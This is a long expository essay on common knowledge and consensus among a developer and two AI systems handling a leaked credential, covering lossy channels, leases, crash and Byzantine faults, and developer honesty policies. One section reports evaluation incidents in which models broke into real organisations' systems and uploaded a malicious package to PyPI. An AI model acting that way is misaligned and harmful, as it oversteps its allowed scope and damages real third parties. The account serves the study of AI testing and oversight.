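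Separating the two ends means cutting the edge where neither message arrives, which has weight q², and at least one of the three edges on the path. The lightest of these three has weight q(1 − q) or (1 − q)², whichever is smaller. Adding q² to each gives the two terms of the formula. Each further round replaces every edge with a ring of four edges, which multiplies the smallest cut by the same factor. Connectedness implies only that the agents must disagree somewhere in the complex, so the weights are needed to calculate how often they will.

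Random loss also changes the result when at least one message is sure to arrive in each round. The factor per round is then q/(1 + q) if q is at most 1/2, and (1 − q)/(1 + q) if q is larger. It peaks at 1/3 when q = 1/2, which is the best factor achievable against an adversary, and falls to 1/11 at q = 0.1 and 1/19 at q = 0.9. The agents do well on a very bad channel of this kind because exactly one message arrives in almost every round, as the flip rule requires.

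### Three or more agents

With three agents, choosing a fraction can help. Fraigniaud and colleagues find the best one-round protocol for every loss rate. If messages arrive at least half the time, an agent that has heard a value different from its own should choose 1/2, and the expected gap is q. If messages arrive between about 35% and 50% of the time, the agent should choose 1/2 after hearing the other value once and switch completely after hearing it twice. Below about 35%, the agent should never choose a fraction, and should switch only if it has heard the other value and not its own.

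A fraction could be a setting, such as the share of requests to block, but half a key is useless. The expected gap also limits how often the agents differ. If the smallest nonzero gap is 1/2 and the expected gap is q, the agents differ with probability at most 2q.

Large groups do better because agents can relay messages for one another. In one of the paper's protocols, every agent with the value 1 sends it to everyone in the first round. In the second round, everyone who has the value 1 or has heard it sends it again. Anyone who has heard it by the end chooses 1. This is a natural way to spread D's notice. With only D, A and B and a loss rate of 0.1, A misses the notice only if both of D's messages to A are lost and the relay through B also fails. This has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.19, or about 0.2%, compared with 1% if D sends two copies and nobody relays them.

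For n agents, the probability that anyone misses the notice is at most n(1 − (1 − q)²)^n. With 20 agents and q = 0.1, this is less than one in ten trillion. The figure relies heavily on the assumption that routes through different agents fail independently. If an outage cuts D off during both rounds, no agent receives the notice, so none can relay it. Fraigniaud and colleagues cite arguments that independent loss is realistic for brief, unrelated faults in wireless networks, but those arguments do not cover copies of an AI system running in the same data centre.

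*Consensus with Stochastic Broadcast* (2026) considers the opposite extreme, where each broadcast reaches every other agent or none. If D broadcasts the notice over such a channel, A and B always receive the same copies, so they never split. When a copy arrives, A knows that B has it too, and p is common knowledge between A and B. The complex no longer contains the triangles where only one of them has the notice, so no walk through A's and B's vertices leads from "both have it" to "no leak". D still doesn't know whether any of its broadcasts got through.

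If even one broadcast in a billion could reach A but not B, those triangles would return and A and B would lose their common knowledge. The risk that they act differently would rise from zero to at most a few in a billion.

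## The case for establishing shared facts before deployment

Halpern and Moses's theorem limits the common knowledge that messages can add, but not what the agents have in common before anyone sends a message. A rule that holds in every global state that could arise is common knowledge from the start, because the complex contains no facet where it fails. Losing messages does not change this. The developer, D, could therefore settle as much as possible before deployment, while it can still install A and B from the same files and test them side by side, and leave only the rest to notices.

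### Which facts D can settle in advance

The facts that D can establish before deployment include a protocol ("D sends a notice when it finds a leak and never otherwise"), a default ("keep the old key unless a notice arrives"), a choice between options ("if you change keys, use key 0") and a policy that D has published. D cannot establish p in advance, because whether the credential leaks depends on events after deployment. The complex must therefore include facets with a leak and facets without one.

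A rule that depends on a fact is of little use to an agent that cannot observe that fact. The rule "If the credential is compromised, change keys at midnight" may be common knowledge, but an agent cannot follow it until it learns of the compromise. The most useful rules depend on things every agent can check without a message, such as the time.

Making a rule hold in every global state is also hard. If B might still be running an older version that lacks the rule, the complex has extra triangles in which A's local state is the same as before but B does not follow the rule. A then no longer knows that the rule applies to B, so the group does not reach even level 1. D can prevent this by releasing neither system until both have the rule.

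### Knowing each other's strategies

A learns p from a notice only because A knows D's protocol. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) makes such assumptions explicit by listing who knows whose strategy. A strategy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. The entry BA means that B knows A's strategy, and ABA means that A knows that B knows it. A's strategy is common knowledge between A and B when the list contains every alternating sequence of A and B that ends in A.

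They illustrate one of these levels with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The players must lay out cards in order, starting with a 1. Alice sees that Bob, who plays next, has a 1 and that Carol, who plays after him, has a 2. Alice uses a hint to tell Carol about her 2 instead of telling Bob about his 1. If Bob knows that Alice does this only when he has a 1, he plays his 1 and Carol follows with her 2, so one hint gets two cards played. Alice can safely give this hint only if she knows that Bob knows her strategy.

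Sierra Miranda and Studer's main theorem concerns an unannounced choice. Two agents, A and B, start with the values 0 and 1 and exchange them reliably, so both values are common knowledge. A then chooses the smaller value without telling B, though it could have chosen the larger. They prove that A's choice is common knowledge if and only if A's strategy is. If B does not know the strategy, B cannot rule out that A chose 1. If B knows the strategy but A does not know that B does, then A does not know that B knows the choice. In general, if a level of knowledge about the strategy is missing, so is the corresponding level of knowledge about the choice.

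A reliable public announcement would also work, so the theorem does not make an agreed strategy necessary for every choice. D, A and B cannot make such an announcement on a lossy channel, so they have to rely on strategies. But B can infer A's choice from A's strategy only if B also knows what A based the choice on. D can therefore make the systems' choice of replacement key common knowledge in advance, but whether they will change keys today cannot become common knowledge in this way if it depends on a notice that could be lost.

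In Sierra Miranda and Studer's model, negative introspection (the axiom that agents know what they do not know) can fail, but it holds when all strategies are common knowledge.

### Copies of one model

Suppose A and B are copies of the same language model. They have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to its input, but each has its own context, which contains the instructions, messages and other text it has received.

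The copies have the same strategy without exchanging any messages, in the sense that they have the same probabilities of taking each action when given the same context. If A knows that B is a copy, A might work out what B would do with the notice by considering what A itself would do. But A still does not know whether B's context contains the notice. Identical weights can make a rule common knowledge without doing the same for an event that only some contexts record.

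A and B may not even share a strategy. D may have updated one copy or given it different instructions. Language models usually generate output partly at random, so two copies with the same context can act differently. A copy may also be bad at predicting what it would do in another context. If A and B must choose the same key, it is more reliable for D to specify key 0 in advance than to expect them to reason alike.

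### A permission that expires

A lease, which gives its holder certain rights for a limited time, lets D settle in advance when A and B will stop using the credential. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed them for computers that keep copies of files from a central server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, say for ten seconds, the server does not let anyone change the file without that computer's approval. If the server cannot reach the computer, it waits for the lease to expire and then allows the change. The server can conclude that the computer's rights have ended "after a passage of time, possibly in the absence of communication".

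D could give A and B permission to use the credential until noon, with a built-in rule that they stop then unless they have received a renewal for another hour. Suppose their clocks never differ from D's by more than a second. If D finds a leak and sends no renewal, D knows when its own clock reads 12:00:01 that both systems have stopped, even if messages have been lost. D can then make the database refuse the old key without interrupting either system in the middle of a task.

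The rule is common knowledge, but making it common knowledge that both systems have stopped is harder. Suppose renewals are impossible. Because the clocks may differ by a second, the level of shared knowledge still only rises with time, as it did for the notice with an uncertain delay. But it is timestamped common knowledge, for the clock reading 12:00:01, that both have stopped.

Renewals have to cross the lossy channel. If D sends them whenever it has found no leak, there are again five global states:

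| Global state at noon | A | B | Who knows whether there is a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak, so no renewals sent | stops | stops | only D |
| No leak, both renewals arrive | continues | continues | D, A and B |
| No leak, only A's arrives | continues | stops | D and A |
| No leak, only B's arrives | stops | continues | D and B |
| No leak, neither arrives | stops | stops | only D |

The complex is the same house as before, but the roof now represents the leak. A and B both stop there even though neither knows p, because as far as each can tell, it may only have missed a renewal. The group can therefore stop safely without sharing any knowledge of p.

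The drawback is that a lost renewal interrupts work even when there is no leak, and may stop only one of the two systems, whereas a lost notice leaves a system using a stolen credential. If D sends six copies of every renewal and the channel independently loses each message with a probability of one in ten, the risk of a split is about two in a million each hour. That is the same as it was for the notice, but it adds up to 1.7% over a year of continuous use.

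If D finds a leak just after renewing the lease, it may have to wait almost an hour before both systems are sure to have stopped. D can ask them to stop early and change the database as soon as both confirm, but a confirmation may be lost. The thief can act during the wait, so D may prefer to change the database at once, even though this will interrupt A's and B's work. Shorter leases reduce the wait but need more renewals. In the system that Gray and Cheriton measured, even a ten-second lease cut the number of messages needed to keep copies up to date to a tenth of the number needed to check at every use.

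Leases also depend on clocks. Gray and Cheriton point out that lost messages only slow their system down, but some clock errors make it fail. If the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, the server may treat a lease as expired while the holder is still using it. The opposite errors only cause extra traffic.

The clocks can show different times as long as the rate at which they drift apart has a known limit. The lease can then be a duration. Suppose A's clock runs at most 0.1% slower than D's. A asks for an hour, starts counting when it sends the request, and stops after 3,596 seconds on its own clock. By then, fewer than 3,600 seconds have passed on D's clock since D granted the lease. The limit on drift is another fact that must hold in every global state. The guarantee fails if an operator can pause A's machine and its clock stops too.

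### Genuine notices and staged ones

The main objection to this approach is that a system may not know whether its developer told it the truth. Developers often make false statements to AI systems in tests. For example, D might send A a false leak notice to check that A changes keys correctly.

If A cannot tell such a notice from a genuine one, the complex needs another triangle in which there is no leak but A is still at a1, the vertex for having received the notice. A then does not know p even when a genuine notice arrives, and acknowledgements do not help. The same would be true if somebody could forge notices.

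The same doubt can apply to rules. D also chose A's training data and instructions, so A may be unable to confirm that "D never sends a notice without a leak" is true. This doubt matters less for rules about A's own behavior. If D has built A to stop at noon, A can stop without believing anything D has told it. A's knowledge of how D and B behave is more fragile because it depends on what D has told it.

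A could also treat every notice as genuine by default. Changing keys unnecessarily usually does little harm, so A can act on the notice without knowing p. This would be a poor default for a notice to delete the database.

### Honesty policies

D could remove the doubt by marking genuine notices and never staged ones. A would then have separate vertices for marked and unmarked notices, and p would be true at every triangle containing the vertex for the marked notice. The group would be back at level 1 when both notices arrived.

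Lukas Finnveden proposes a mark of this kind in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*. Finnveden's main concern is deals. A developer might want to offer an AI system something in return for evidence that its goals differ from the developer's, but the system could reasonably suspect that the offer was a test. Finnveden makes three proposals:

- Developers should not deceive AI systems about the kinds of deals they may later want to offer sincerely.
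- They should choose an "honesty string", a piece of text that guarantees the honesty of whatever accompanies it outside the initial training data, and filter it out of other people's messages.
- They should compensate AI systems for harm that results from helping them, especially if the systems were deceived.

Of these, the honesty string would help A most in recognising a genuine notice. Compensation would give A a reason to act as if the notice were true, but would not help A determine whether it was.

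The proposals allow most tests, including staged opportunities to misbehave. But Finnveden objects to an experiment in the *Sleeper agents* paper that resembled an honest negotiation, because the researchers did not follow through even when the model confessed.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) develops the idea using an imaginary AI company. The company commits not to intentionally deceive its models in any statement enclosed in "honesty tags". It trains the models to recognise the tags, removes them from users' messages and lets only designated administrators use them. It logs every authorised use, and a compliance officer publishes a report each quarter. The company would use the tags rarely, for important messages that a model might otherwise distrust, which could include a notice about a stolen credential.

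The policy has two exceptions. The initial training data may contain the tags next to false statements, so that models can learn from real discussions of the policy. The company may also test a model with false tagged statements if the model must withstand any input and the company cannot filter out the tags, but it must then train that model not to trust tagged statements. The second exception matters for common knowledge because A does not know that B will trust a tagged notice if A cannot rule out that B is such a model.

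Both proposals recommend adopting a policy early and in public. Finnveden argues that a company is more likely to keep a promise if breaking it would be embarrassing. People would also discuss the policy online, and later models would be trained on those discussions. A capable model might recognise the discussions as real, or doubt that a company would fake so many. A company that waits until it urgently needs a model's trust would have no such record to point to.

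Forethought acknowledges that this record is evidence but not proof, because the company also controls the training data. The policy a model has learned about might itself be part of a test. A cryptographic signature may not solve this, because Finnveden knows of no way for a language model to check one without external tools, and the company could tamper with those tools. A can know p from a tagged notice only if A can rule out every global state in which D breaks the policy or someone gets a false tagged message past the filter. A long public record can make such states seem unlikely, but it does not remove them from the complex.

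Forethought is unsure that its draft is the best version, or that any policy of this kind is the best approach. It spent only a few days on the draft and has not worked out how a company could change the policy or how firmly it should commit to each part. Publishing the tags would help models believe in the policy but would also make the tags easier to misuse. Constantly reminding a model of the policy could distract it from its work and spoil some experiments. Forethought is also unsure how the policy should treat beliefs that a developer induces by altering a model directly instead of giving it text.

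### When the developer is wrong too

Honesty does not help if the developer is mistaken. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company's models had to find hidden information by breaking into fictional targets. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration gave them access, and they broke into the systems of real organisations. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about the misconfiguration. Forethought's draft policy would have allowed Anthropic to put the prompt's false statement between honesty tags, because it forbids only intentional deception.

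Anthropic's follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), added a fourth incident. Anthropic knew it was running a test but wrongly thought the models could not reach the internet. The models had the same false information, but they were also receiving replies from real computers. Together, Anthropic and the models had strong evidence that the targets were real. Anthropic worked this out months after the earliest incident, when it reviewed its test records.

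In the most serious incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. It had reasoned early on that this would be a real and unacceptable attack if the internet was real. According to Anthropic, it then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers it reached gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of these outputs to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. With the same weights and outputs but without the earlier context, the copies usually reached the opposite conclusion. A would therefore be unwise to assume that B will interpret a notice as A does just because they are copies.

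It is not clear what the model believed. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated. Anthropic found no single cause, but suggests models may lean this way when uncertain because so many of their training environments are simulations. If so, training gave the models a shared assumption before deployment that nobody intended and that was false in this case.

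Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. At one point in the incident, Mythos 5 said the internet might be real in about 11% of replays. Stronger signs that it was real raised this to 88%, but the model still went ahead about as often. When a line stated outright that the target was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. An explicit statement can therefore work where weaker evidence does not, but only if its author knows the truth.

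Telling a model that a target is real does not always stop it from attacking. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed the incident, further evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a note prohibiting access stopped the attack.

A model can follow a rule such as "act only on the systems named in your task" without knowing whether it is in a test, because the rule applies equally either way. But giving a model a rule does not ensure that the model follows it in every global state. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of this kind just before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped in 90% of replays, compared with 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A rule that D gives A before deployment may likewise become less effective as A's context grows.

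D can get a firmer guarantee by enforcing the rule outside the model. If the database rejects the credential after noon, A cannot use it, whatever A concludes about the lease. D still has to verify that the database does this, since Anthropic also believed its tests had a barrier the models could not cross.

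## How the answer changes when agents stop or lie

So far, messages could be lost, but D, A and B always kept working. If every message arrives but agents may stop, the agents still working can gain common knowledge of p after a fixed number of rounds. If agents may lie or misremember, they usually can't know p and can only hold a weaker attitude toward it. A developer therefore has to decide what can fail before choosing how much shared knowledge to aim for.

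### Why t + 1 rounds are enough

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Byzantine Environment* (Dwork and Moses, 1986) studies n agents that work in synchronised rounds over links that never lose a message. At most t of them may crash. An agent that crashes during a round may have sent all, some or none of that round's messages, and it sends nothing in later rounds. If every working agent sends everything it knows to all the others in each round, an agent that hears nothing from another in a round can conclude that the other has crashed.

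After t + 1 rounds, any fact about the agents' starting states that is distributed knowledge among the working agents is also common knowledge among them. So if the working agents could discover the leak by pooling what they know, the leak is common knowledge among them.

*Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Moses, 1986) proves this by using a round in which no agent crashes. If at most t agents crash, and each crashes at most once, then at least one of the first t + 1 rounds has no crashes. In that round, every working agent receives everything the other working agents know. From then on, they all know the same facts about the starting states, because no working agent has anything new to tell the others.

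In every global state that could arise after t + 1 rounds, at least one round has been free of crashes, and the agents don't need to know which. So in every such state, if one working agent knows p, all of them do. p is then common knowledge among them by the induction rule.

The agents must wait an extra round for each crash that could have happened, even if none did. Moses proves that, when t is at most n − 2, a walk still connects any two crash-free states after t rounds, even if their starting states differ.

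Early crashes can shorten the wait. For each round k, count the crashes so far that the working agents could establish by pooling what they know, and subtract k. Let w be the largest result, or 0 if none is positive. The working agents then need exactly t + 1 − w rounds to gain common knowledge of facts about the starting states. If t is 3 and nobody crashes, they need four rounds. If three agents crash in round 1 and the others notice, w is 2 and they need only two rounds, because no more agents can crash. No protocol can do better for the same starting states and crashes.

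Moses shows that the messages can also be short, because the agents need to pass on only the starting states and crashes they know of, not their complete histories.

### Three agents and at most one crash

Suppose at most one of D, A and B crashes, and let p be the fact that D found a leak before round 1. D reports in its messages whether it found one. Since t is 1, two rounds should be enough.

After round 1, if nobody has crashed, all three know p. But A cannot rule out that D crashed after sending A's message and before sending B's. In that case, B would have heard nothing from D and could not rule out that there was no leak. A therefore does not know that B knows p, so E p holds but E^2 p fails. The agents are no better off than when both notices arrived over the lossy channel.

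Round 2 makes the difference:

| What happens in round 1 | Who knows p after round 1 | What is common knowledge after round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody crashes | D, A and B | p, among the agents still working |
| D crashes after reaching only A | A | p, between A and B |
| D crashes before reaching A or B | no working agent | that D reached neither of them, between A and B |
| A crashes | D and B | p, between D and B |

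In the first row, an agent may still crash in round 2, but everyone already has D's message from round 1. If A hears from B in round 2, that confirms B has D's message. If A hears nothing, B has crashed and its knowledge no longer matters. In the second row, D's crash was the only one possible, so A and B both know that their round 2 messages to each other will arrive. A's message tells B about the leak and removes any remaining doubt.

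Common knowledge does not protect A and B in the third row. They agree perfectly, but both keep using the stolen key because neither has learned of the leak.

When agents can crash but the channel is reliable, a message can go missing only if its sender has crashed, so the endless chain of acknowledgements never starts. Over a lossy channel, a sender's last message may be lost while the sender is still running and has to decide what to do.

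The answer depends on whether the number of failures is limited, and those failures need not be crashes. If the channel could lose at most t messages in total, at least one of the first t + 1 rounds would lose none, and every agent would know p after that round. Without such a limit, every round could lose a message.

Both the limit and the assumption that a working agent always sends its messages on time must hold in every global state. If A takes longer than a round to answer, D will treat A as stopped even though A is still using the old key.

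### Why the group is the agents still working

These results would not hold if the group were always D, A and B. Suppose nobody has crashed after ten rounds. D still cannot rule out that A crashed in round 10 after sending D its message. In Dwork and Moses's model, a crashed agent has the same local state, "failed", whether or not there was a leak. If A had crashed, it would therefore not know p. So D does not know that A knows p, and p would never become common knowledge.

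Dwork and Moses define "everyone knows" to mean that every agent still working knows. Each agent can tell whether it is in this group, because a working agent is never in the "failed" state.

This is harder when a faulty agent keeps running. In *Programming Simultaneous Actions Using Common Knowledge*, Moses and Tuttle (1987) consider omission failures, in which a faulty agent follows its protocol but some of its messages are lost. Suppose A is faulty in this way but receives every message sent to it. A may not know that its own messages are being lost.

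Moses and Tuttle take the group N to be the nonfaulty agents, and define

E_N φ = every agent i in N satisfies K_i(i is in N → φ).

Each nonfaulty agent knows that if it is nonfaulty, then φ is true. The "if" condition is necessary because an agent that changes keys knows that it is doing so, but may not know whether it is nonfaulty. With this definition, nonfaulty agents that act together still have common knowledge that the action is permitted.

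An agent that will crash tomorrow is still working today but already counts as faulty, so the "working" agents and the "nonfaulty" agents can be different groups. In *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange*, van der Meyden (2025) found gaps in earlier reasoning about this difference. He proved that one can specify simultaneous agreement, and state the knowledge it requires, in terms of either group without changing the meaning.

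One of Moses and Tuttle's problems resembles D's. An outside signal reaches some agents at an unpredictable time, and all nonfaulty agents must then act in the same round. In their solution, every agent sends everything it knows in each round, and the agents act as soon as it is common knowledge that one of them received the signal. No other protocol acts sooner, and in some cases the agents act just one round after the signal.

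How hard it is to work out what is common knowledge depends on the kind of omission:

| What a faulty agent may fail to do | Working out what is common knowledge |
|---|---|
| Send messages | efficient |
| Receive messages | trivial |
| Send or receive messages | NP-hard |
| Send or receive, but the intended receiver can tell which end was at fault | efficient |

NP-hard means that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. The difficulty in the third row arises because agents can't tell from a missing message whether its sender or its receiver is faulty. A log that records which one is faulty would remove the difficulty. With only three agents, D could check every case. Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden (2025), in *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols*, ran such checks automatically for small groups and found published protocols in which agents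 wait longer than they need to.

These guarantees don't cover faulty agents. A crashed system can do no harm, but one with a faulty connection still holds the stolen key and may change it at the wrong time.

### Complexes with missing agents

A simplicial complex can represent a crash by leaving out the agent that stopped. The global state is a triangle if D, A and B are all working, and an edge between D's vertex and B's if A has crashed. A complex with facets of different sizes is called impure.

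Goubault, Ledent and Rajsbaum (2021), in *A Simplicial Model for KB4_n*, describe one round for three agents with fixed inputs when up to two of them may crash. Their simplicial complex has 13 facets: a triangle where no agent has crashed, nine edges where one has, and three isolated points where two have.

With at most one crash, the three points disappear and 10 facets remain. In the running example, D may start with or without a leak, and each case gives 10 facets. The two cases share one edge, because if D crashes before reaching anyone, A and B end up in the same local states whether or not there is a leak. The complex doesn't determine whether p is true on that edge. The total after round 1 is therefore 19 facets, which form one connected piece.

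After round 2, each of those 19 facets has become a separate piece. If nobody crashed in round 1, all the agents have the same information about that round, and they confirm this in round 2. If one agent crashed, the other two tell each other everything. Either way, what happened in round 1 is now common knowledge among the agents still working, and no walk leads from a state where they know of the leak to one without a leak.

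With unlimited message loss, the complex never becomes disconnected in this way, because A might hear from nobody in any given round. But when at most one agent can crash and D's message fails to reach A in round 1, A is sure to hear from B in round 2, which rules out the outcome that would have kept the facets connected.

If A crashes just after sending its last message, D and B are in the same local states as if A were still working, so they may not notice the crash at first. The edge between those states is then a side of the triangle, so it isn't a facet. To represent such crashes, Goubault and colleagues later allowed any simplex to stand for a global state, including one that is part of a larger simplex.

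### What D can say about a silent system

Suppose D found a leak and sent its messages in round 1, but heard only from B. D can conclude that A has crashed. D's vertex lies on two edges, one where A's message reached B and one where it did not, and A is missing from both. Logicians have proposed three ways to handle the question of whether A knows p.

Goubault, Ledent and Rajsbaum use the two-valued logic KB4_n, which keeps the usual rule that A knows φ at a facet if φ is true at every facet sharing A's vertex. If A has stopped and has no vertex at a facet, no facet meets that condition, so A counts as knowing everything there, including contradictions. The truth axiom therefore fails for stopped agents. Since a working agent never knows a contradiction, "A knows a contradiction" can be used to mean "A has stopped".

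In three-valued logics, a statement can be true, false or undefined. *Unbelievably Complex* (van Ditmarsch, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for such a logic. "A knows φ" is defined at a facet only if A is working there and φ is defined at some facet that shares A's vertex. When defined, it is true if φ is true at every facet sharing A's vertex where φ is defined. Statements about what a stopped agent knows are therefore undefined. The resulting logic is unusual in that even the closure axiom can fail.

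Yang (2025), in *Impure Simplicial Complex and Term-Modal Logic with Assignment Operators*, objects that it is absurd for a stopped agent to know a contradiction, and that the rules for undefined statements are complicated. In his term-modal language, one can't write "A knows p" on its own, only "if A is working, it knows p" or "A is working and knows p".

| Does D know that … | Two-valued | Three-valued | Term-modal |
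|---|---|---|---|
| A knows p? | yes | undefined | cannot be written |
| A knows that p is false? | yes | undefined | cannot be written |
| A does not know p? | no | undefined | cannot be written |
| A has stopped? | yes | cannot be written | yes |
| if A is working, it knows p? | yes | cannot be written | yes |
| A is working and knows p? | no | cannot be written | no |

Suppose D heard from A in round 1. A may have crashed after sending its message to D but before sending one to B, so D still doesn't know whether A is working. The two-valued and three-valued logics both make "D knows that A knows p" true, because the facets without A either count as support for it or are ignored. That would mislead an operator who took it to mean that A was running and had the notice. In Yang's language, D knows that A knows p if A is working, but D doesn't know that A is working and knows p.

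The same choice arises for D, because p is a fact about D and A cannot rule out that D has crashed. Only one of the four resulting readings holds: D knows that if A is working, then A knows that if D is working, then D has found a leak.

In the two-valued logic, stopped agents automatically know everything, so "everyone knows p" depends only on the agents still working. This is the same group as in Dwork and Moses's definition, but the logic doesn't have to mention the group explicitly. That is a practical advantage in a program that calculates common knowledge, while Yang's language is better for reporting the result to people.

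### When agents may lie or misremember

A Byzantine agent may do anything, including send false messages. Kuznets, Schmid, Fruzsa and colleagues have extended the logic of knowledge to such agents. *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (2024) explains that a Byzantine agent may also have false memories of what it did and observed, without being aware of the fault.

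This makes knowledge very hard to get. Suppose A remembers receiving the notice. In another global state, there is no leak and D has sent nothing, but a malfunction has given A the same local state, including that memory. A therefore does not know p. More messages cannot help, since A could misremember those too. For the same reason, D cannot know p from its memory of finding the leak. *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (2023) compares this to the philosophers' brain in a vat, whose experiences could all be false. It concludes that agents that learn only by communicating can know little if some of them may be Byzantine.

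The researchers therefore use two weaker attitudes. An agent believes φ if it knows that φ is true unless it is itself faulty:

Bel_i φ = K_i(correct_i → φ).

This has the same form as Moses and Tuttle's condition for nonfaulty agents. The other attitude is called hope:

H_i φ = correct_i → Bel_i φ.

Hope describes what a message conveys. If B tells A that p is true, A can conclude only that if B is correct (not faulty), then B believes p. This is written H_B p. A cannot conclude that B actually believes p, or that p is true. Because A might also be faulty, A can only believe H_B p, not know it. A faulty agent hopes everything, which fits the fact that others can learn nothing from its messages.

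A can do better if at most f agents are faulty, a standard assumption that *Communication Modalities* (2024) also discusses. Suppose f is 1, and D and B have each found signs of the leak independently. If both tell A that they believe p, at least one of them is a correct agent. A correct agent's beliefs are true, so A believes p.

This doesn't work if D is the only witness. B can honestly tell A only that D reported a leak. If D is faulty, it may have told both systems the same falsehood, and B's message adds no evidence of a leak. Relays protect A and B against lost messages and against a faulty relay, but not against a faulty source. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) proves that to have even hope that an event occurred, an agent needs a chain of messages from that event in which every sender was still correct when it sent its message.

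Agents that cannot know p may still have common belief of it. Van der Meyden defines common belief by repeating "every agent in the group believes" without end, as common knowledge does with "everyone knows". If the group consists of the correct agents and is never empty, whatever they commonly believe is true, because a correct agent's belief in this sense cannot be false. Correct agents can therefore still coordinate, even though they cannot tell that they are correct.

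Alpturer and colleagues note that a deterministic protocol can bring n agents to a consensus despite t Byzantine ones only if 3t is less than n. With only three agents, D, A and B cannot tolerate a Byzantine one, and would need a fourth agent to do so. Signatures that nobody can forge relax this limit, but they don't help if the stolen credential is the one that signs the messages.

Most of this work assumes that a faulty agent stays faulty. *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery* does not make that assumption, which matters to a developer who can restart A from a clean copy.

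### Complexes for belief

In the complexes used so far, an agent cannot have false beliefs. A working agent always considers the actual facet possible, because that facet contains its vertex. A complex can represent a mistaken agent only if the agent can ignore some of the facets that contain its vertex.

In the directed complexes of van Ditmarsch and colleagues, each vertex has a list of the simplices that its agent takes into account there. Suppose B tells A that it received D's notice, then says that it did not. A may stop taking any of B's local states into account, even though B is still working. A's beliefs about B's beliefs are then undefined, but A can still have correct beliefs about D. A's beliefs can be false, but they are always consistent with one another.

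In *A Semantics for Belief in Simplicial Complexes*, Bjorndahl and Sink (2026) keep every agent in every facet and give each agent its own smaller complex inside the main one. An agent A believes φ at a facet if φ is true at every facet of A's smaller complex that shares A's vertex with that facet. Byzantine agents' beliefs fit this scheme if A's smaller complex contains the facets where A is correct, provided that A can never tell from its local state that it is faulty.

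Adding a sixth triangle, d0a1b0, to the house shows why each agent needs its own smaller complex. The new triangle represents a forged notice that reaches A when there is no leak. If A trusts all notices, its smaller complex is the original house, and A believes p at the new triangle even though p is false there. If B's smaller complex were also the original house, B would have to believe that all of A's beliefs were true. Bjorndahl and Sink prove that this happens whenever two agents share a smaller complex. If B's smaller complex includes the new triangle, B can consider it possible that a forger has fooled A.

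In these models, common belief can also arise easily over a lossy channel. Suppose D, A and B all assume that messages always arrive, so their smaller complexes contain only the triangles for "both notices arrive" and "no leak". When both notices arrive, p is common belief without any replies or extra rounds. But if the channel loses B's notice, D and A still believe that p is common belief, while B believes that there is no leak, so only A changes keys.

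## Which joint actions require common knowledge

Over a lossy channel, D and A can reach any finite level of shared knowledge but never common knowledge. How much this limits them depends on what they have to do. If neither may ever change keys without the other, level 100 is no better than level 1, because a guaranteed simultaneous change would itself have to be common knowledge. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a game in which even agents that accept some risk gain nothing from a hundred levels.

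### The electronic mail game

In a version without B, D and A each decide for themselves whether to change keys. A leak happens with probability 1/2, and only D can detect it. If there is a leak and both change keys, each gets a payoff of 1. An agent that changes alone, or when there is no leak, loses 2. An agent that keeps the old key gets 0. *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) uses these payoffs in a variant of Rubinstein's game. An agent expects to gain from changing only if it thinks the probability that there is a leak and the other agent also changes is more than 2/3, since at exactly 2/3 the expected payoff is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0.

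When D finds a leak, its computer sends the notice. Each computer then automatically acknowledges every message it receives until the channel loses one, which it does with probability 0.1 per message. The global states form the acknowledgement path, with a probability on each edge.

| Agent | What it has received | Chance of the worse possibility | Most it can expect from changing |
|---|---|---|---|
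| A | nothing | 10/11 (no leak) | −19/11 |
| D | no reply to the notice | 10/19 (A never got the notice) | −11/19 |
| A | the notice | 10/19 (D never got A's reply) | −11/19 |
| D | one reply | 10/19 (A never got D's second message) | −11/19 |

D keeps the old key when there is no leak. If A has received no message, there is probably no leak, so A would expect to lose by changing keys even if D always changed after finding a leak. A therefore keeps the old key.

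Suppose D has sent the notice and received no reply. The channel lost either the notice (probability 0.1) or the reply (0.9 × 0.1), so the odds are 10 to 9 that A has received nothing and will keep the old key. Even if A were certain to change after receiving the notice, D's expected payoff from changing would be −2 × 10/19 + 1 × 9/19 = −11/19, so D keeps the old key. If A has received the notice but no answer to its reply, the odds are again 10 to 9 that D never got the reply, so A also keeps the old key. The same argument applies at every later step, so neither agent ever changes keys, however many messages arrive.

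Making the channel more reliable does not help. If the channel loses each message with probability ε, an agent waiting for a reply assigns a probability of 1/(2 − ε), which is always more than half, to its last message being lost. With a loss rate of one in a million, about a million messages arrive on average before one is lost, so D and A have about a million levels of shared knowledge, but they still keep the stolen key.

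### Common belief with a high probability

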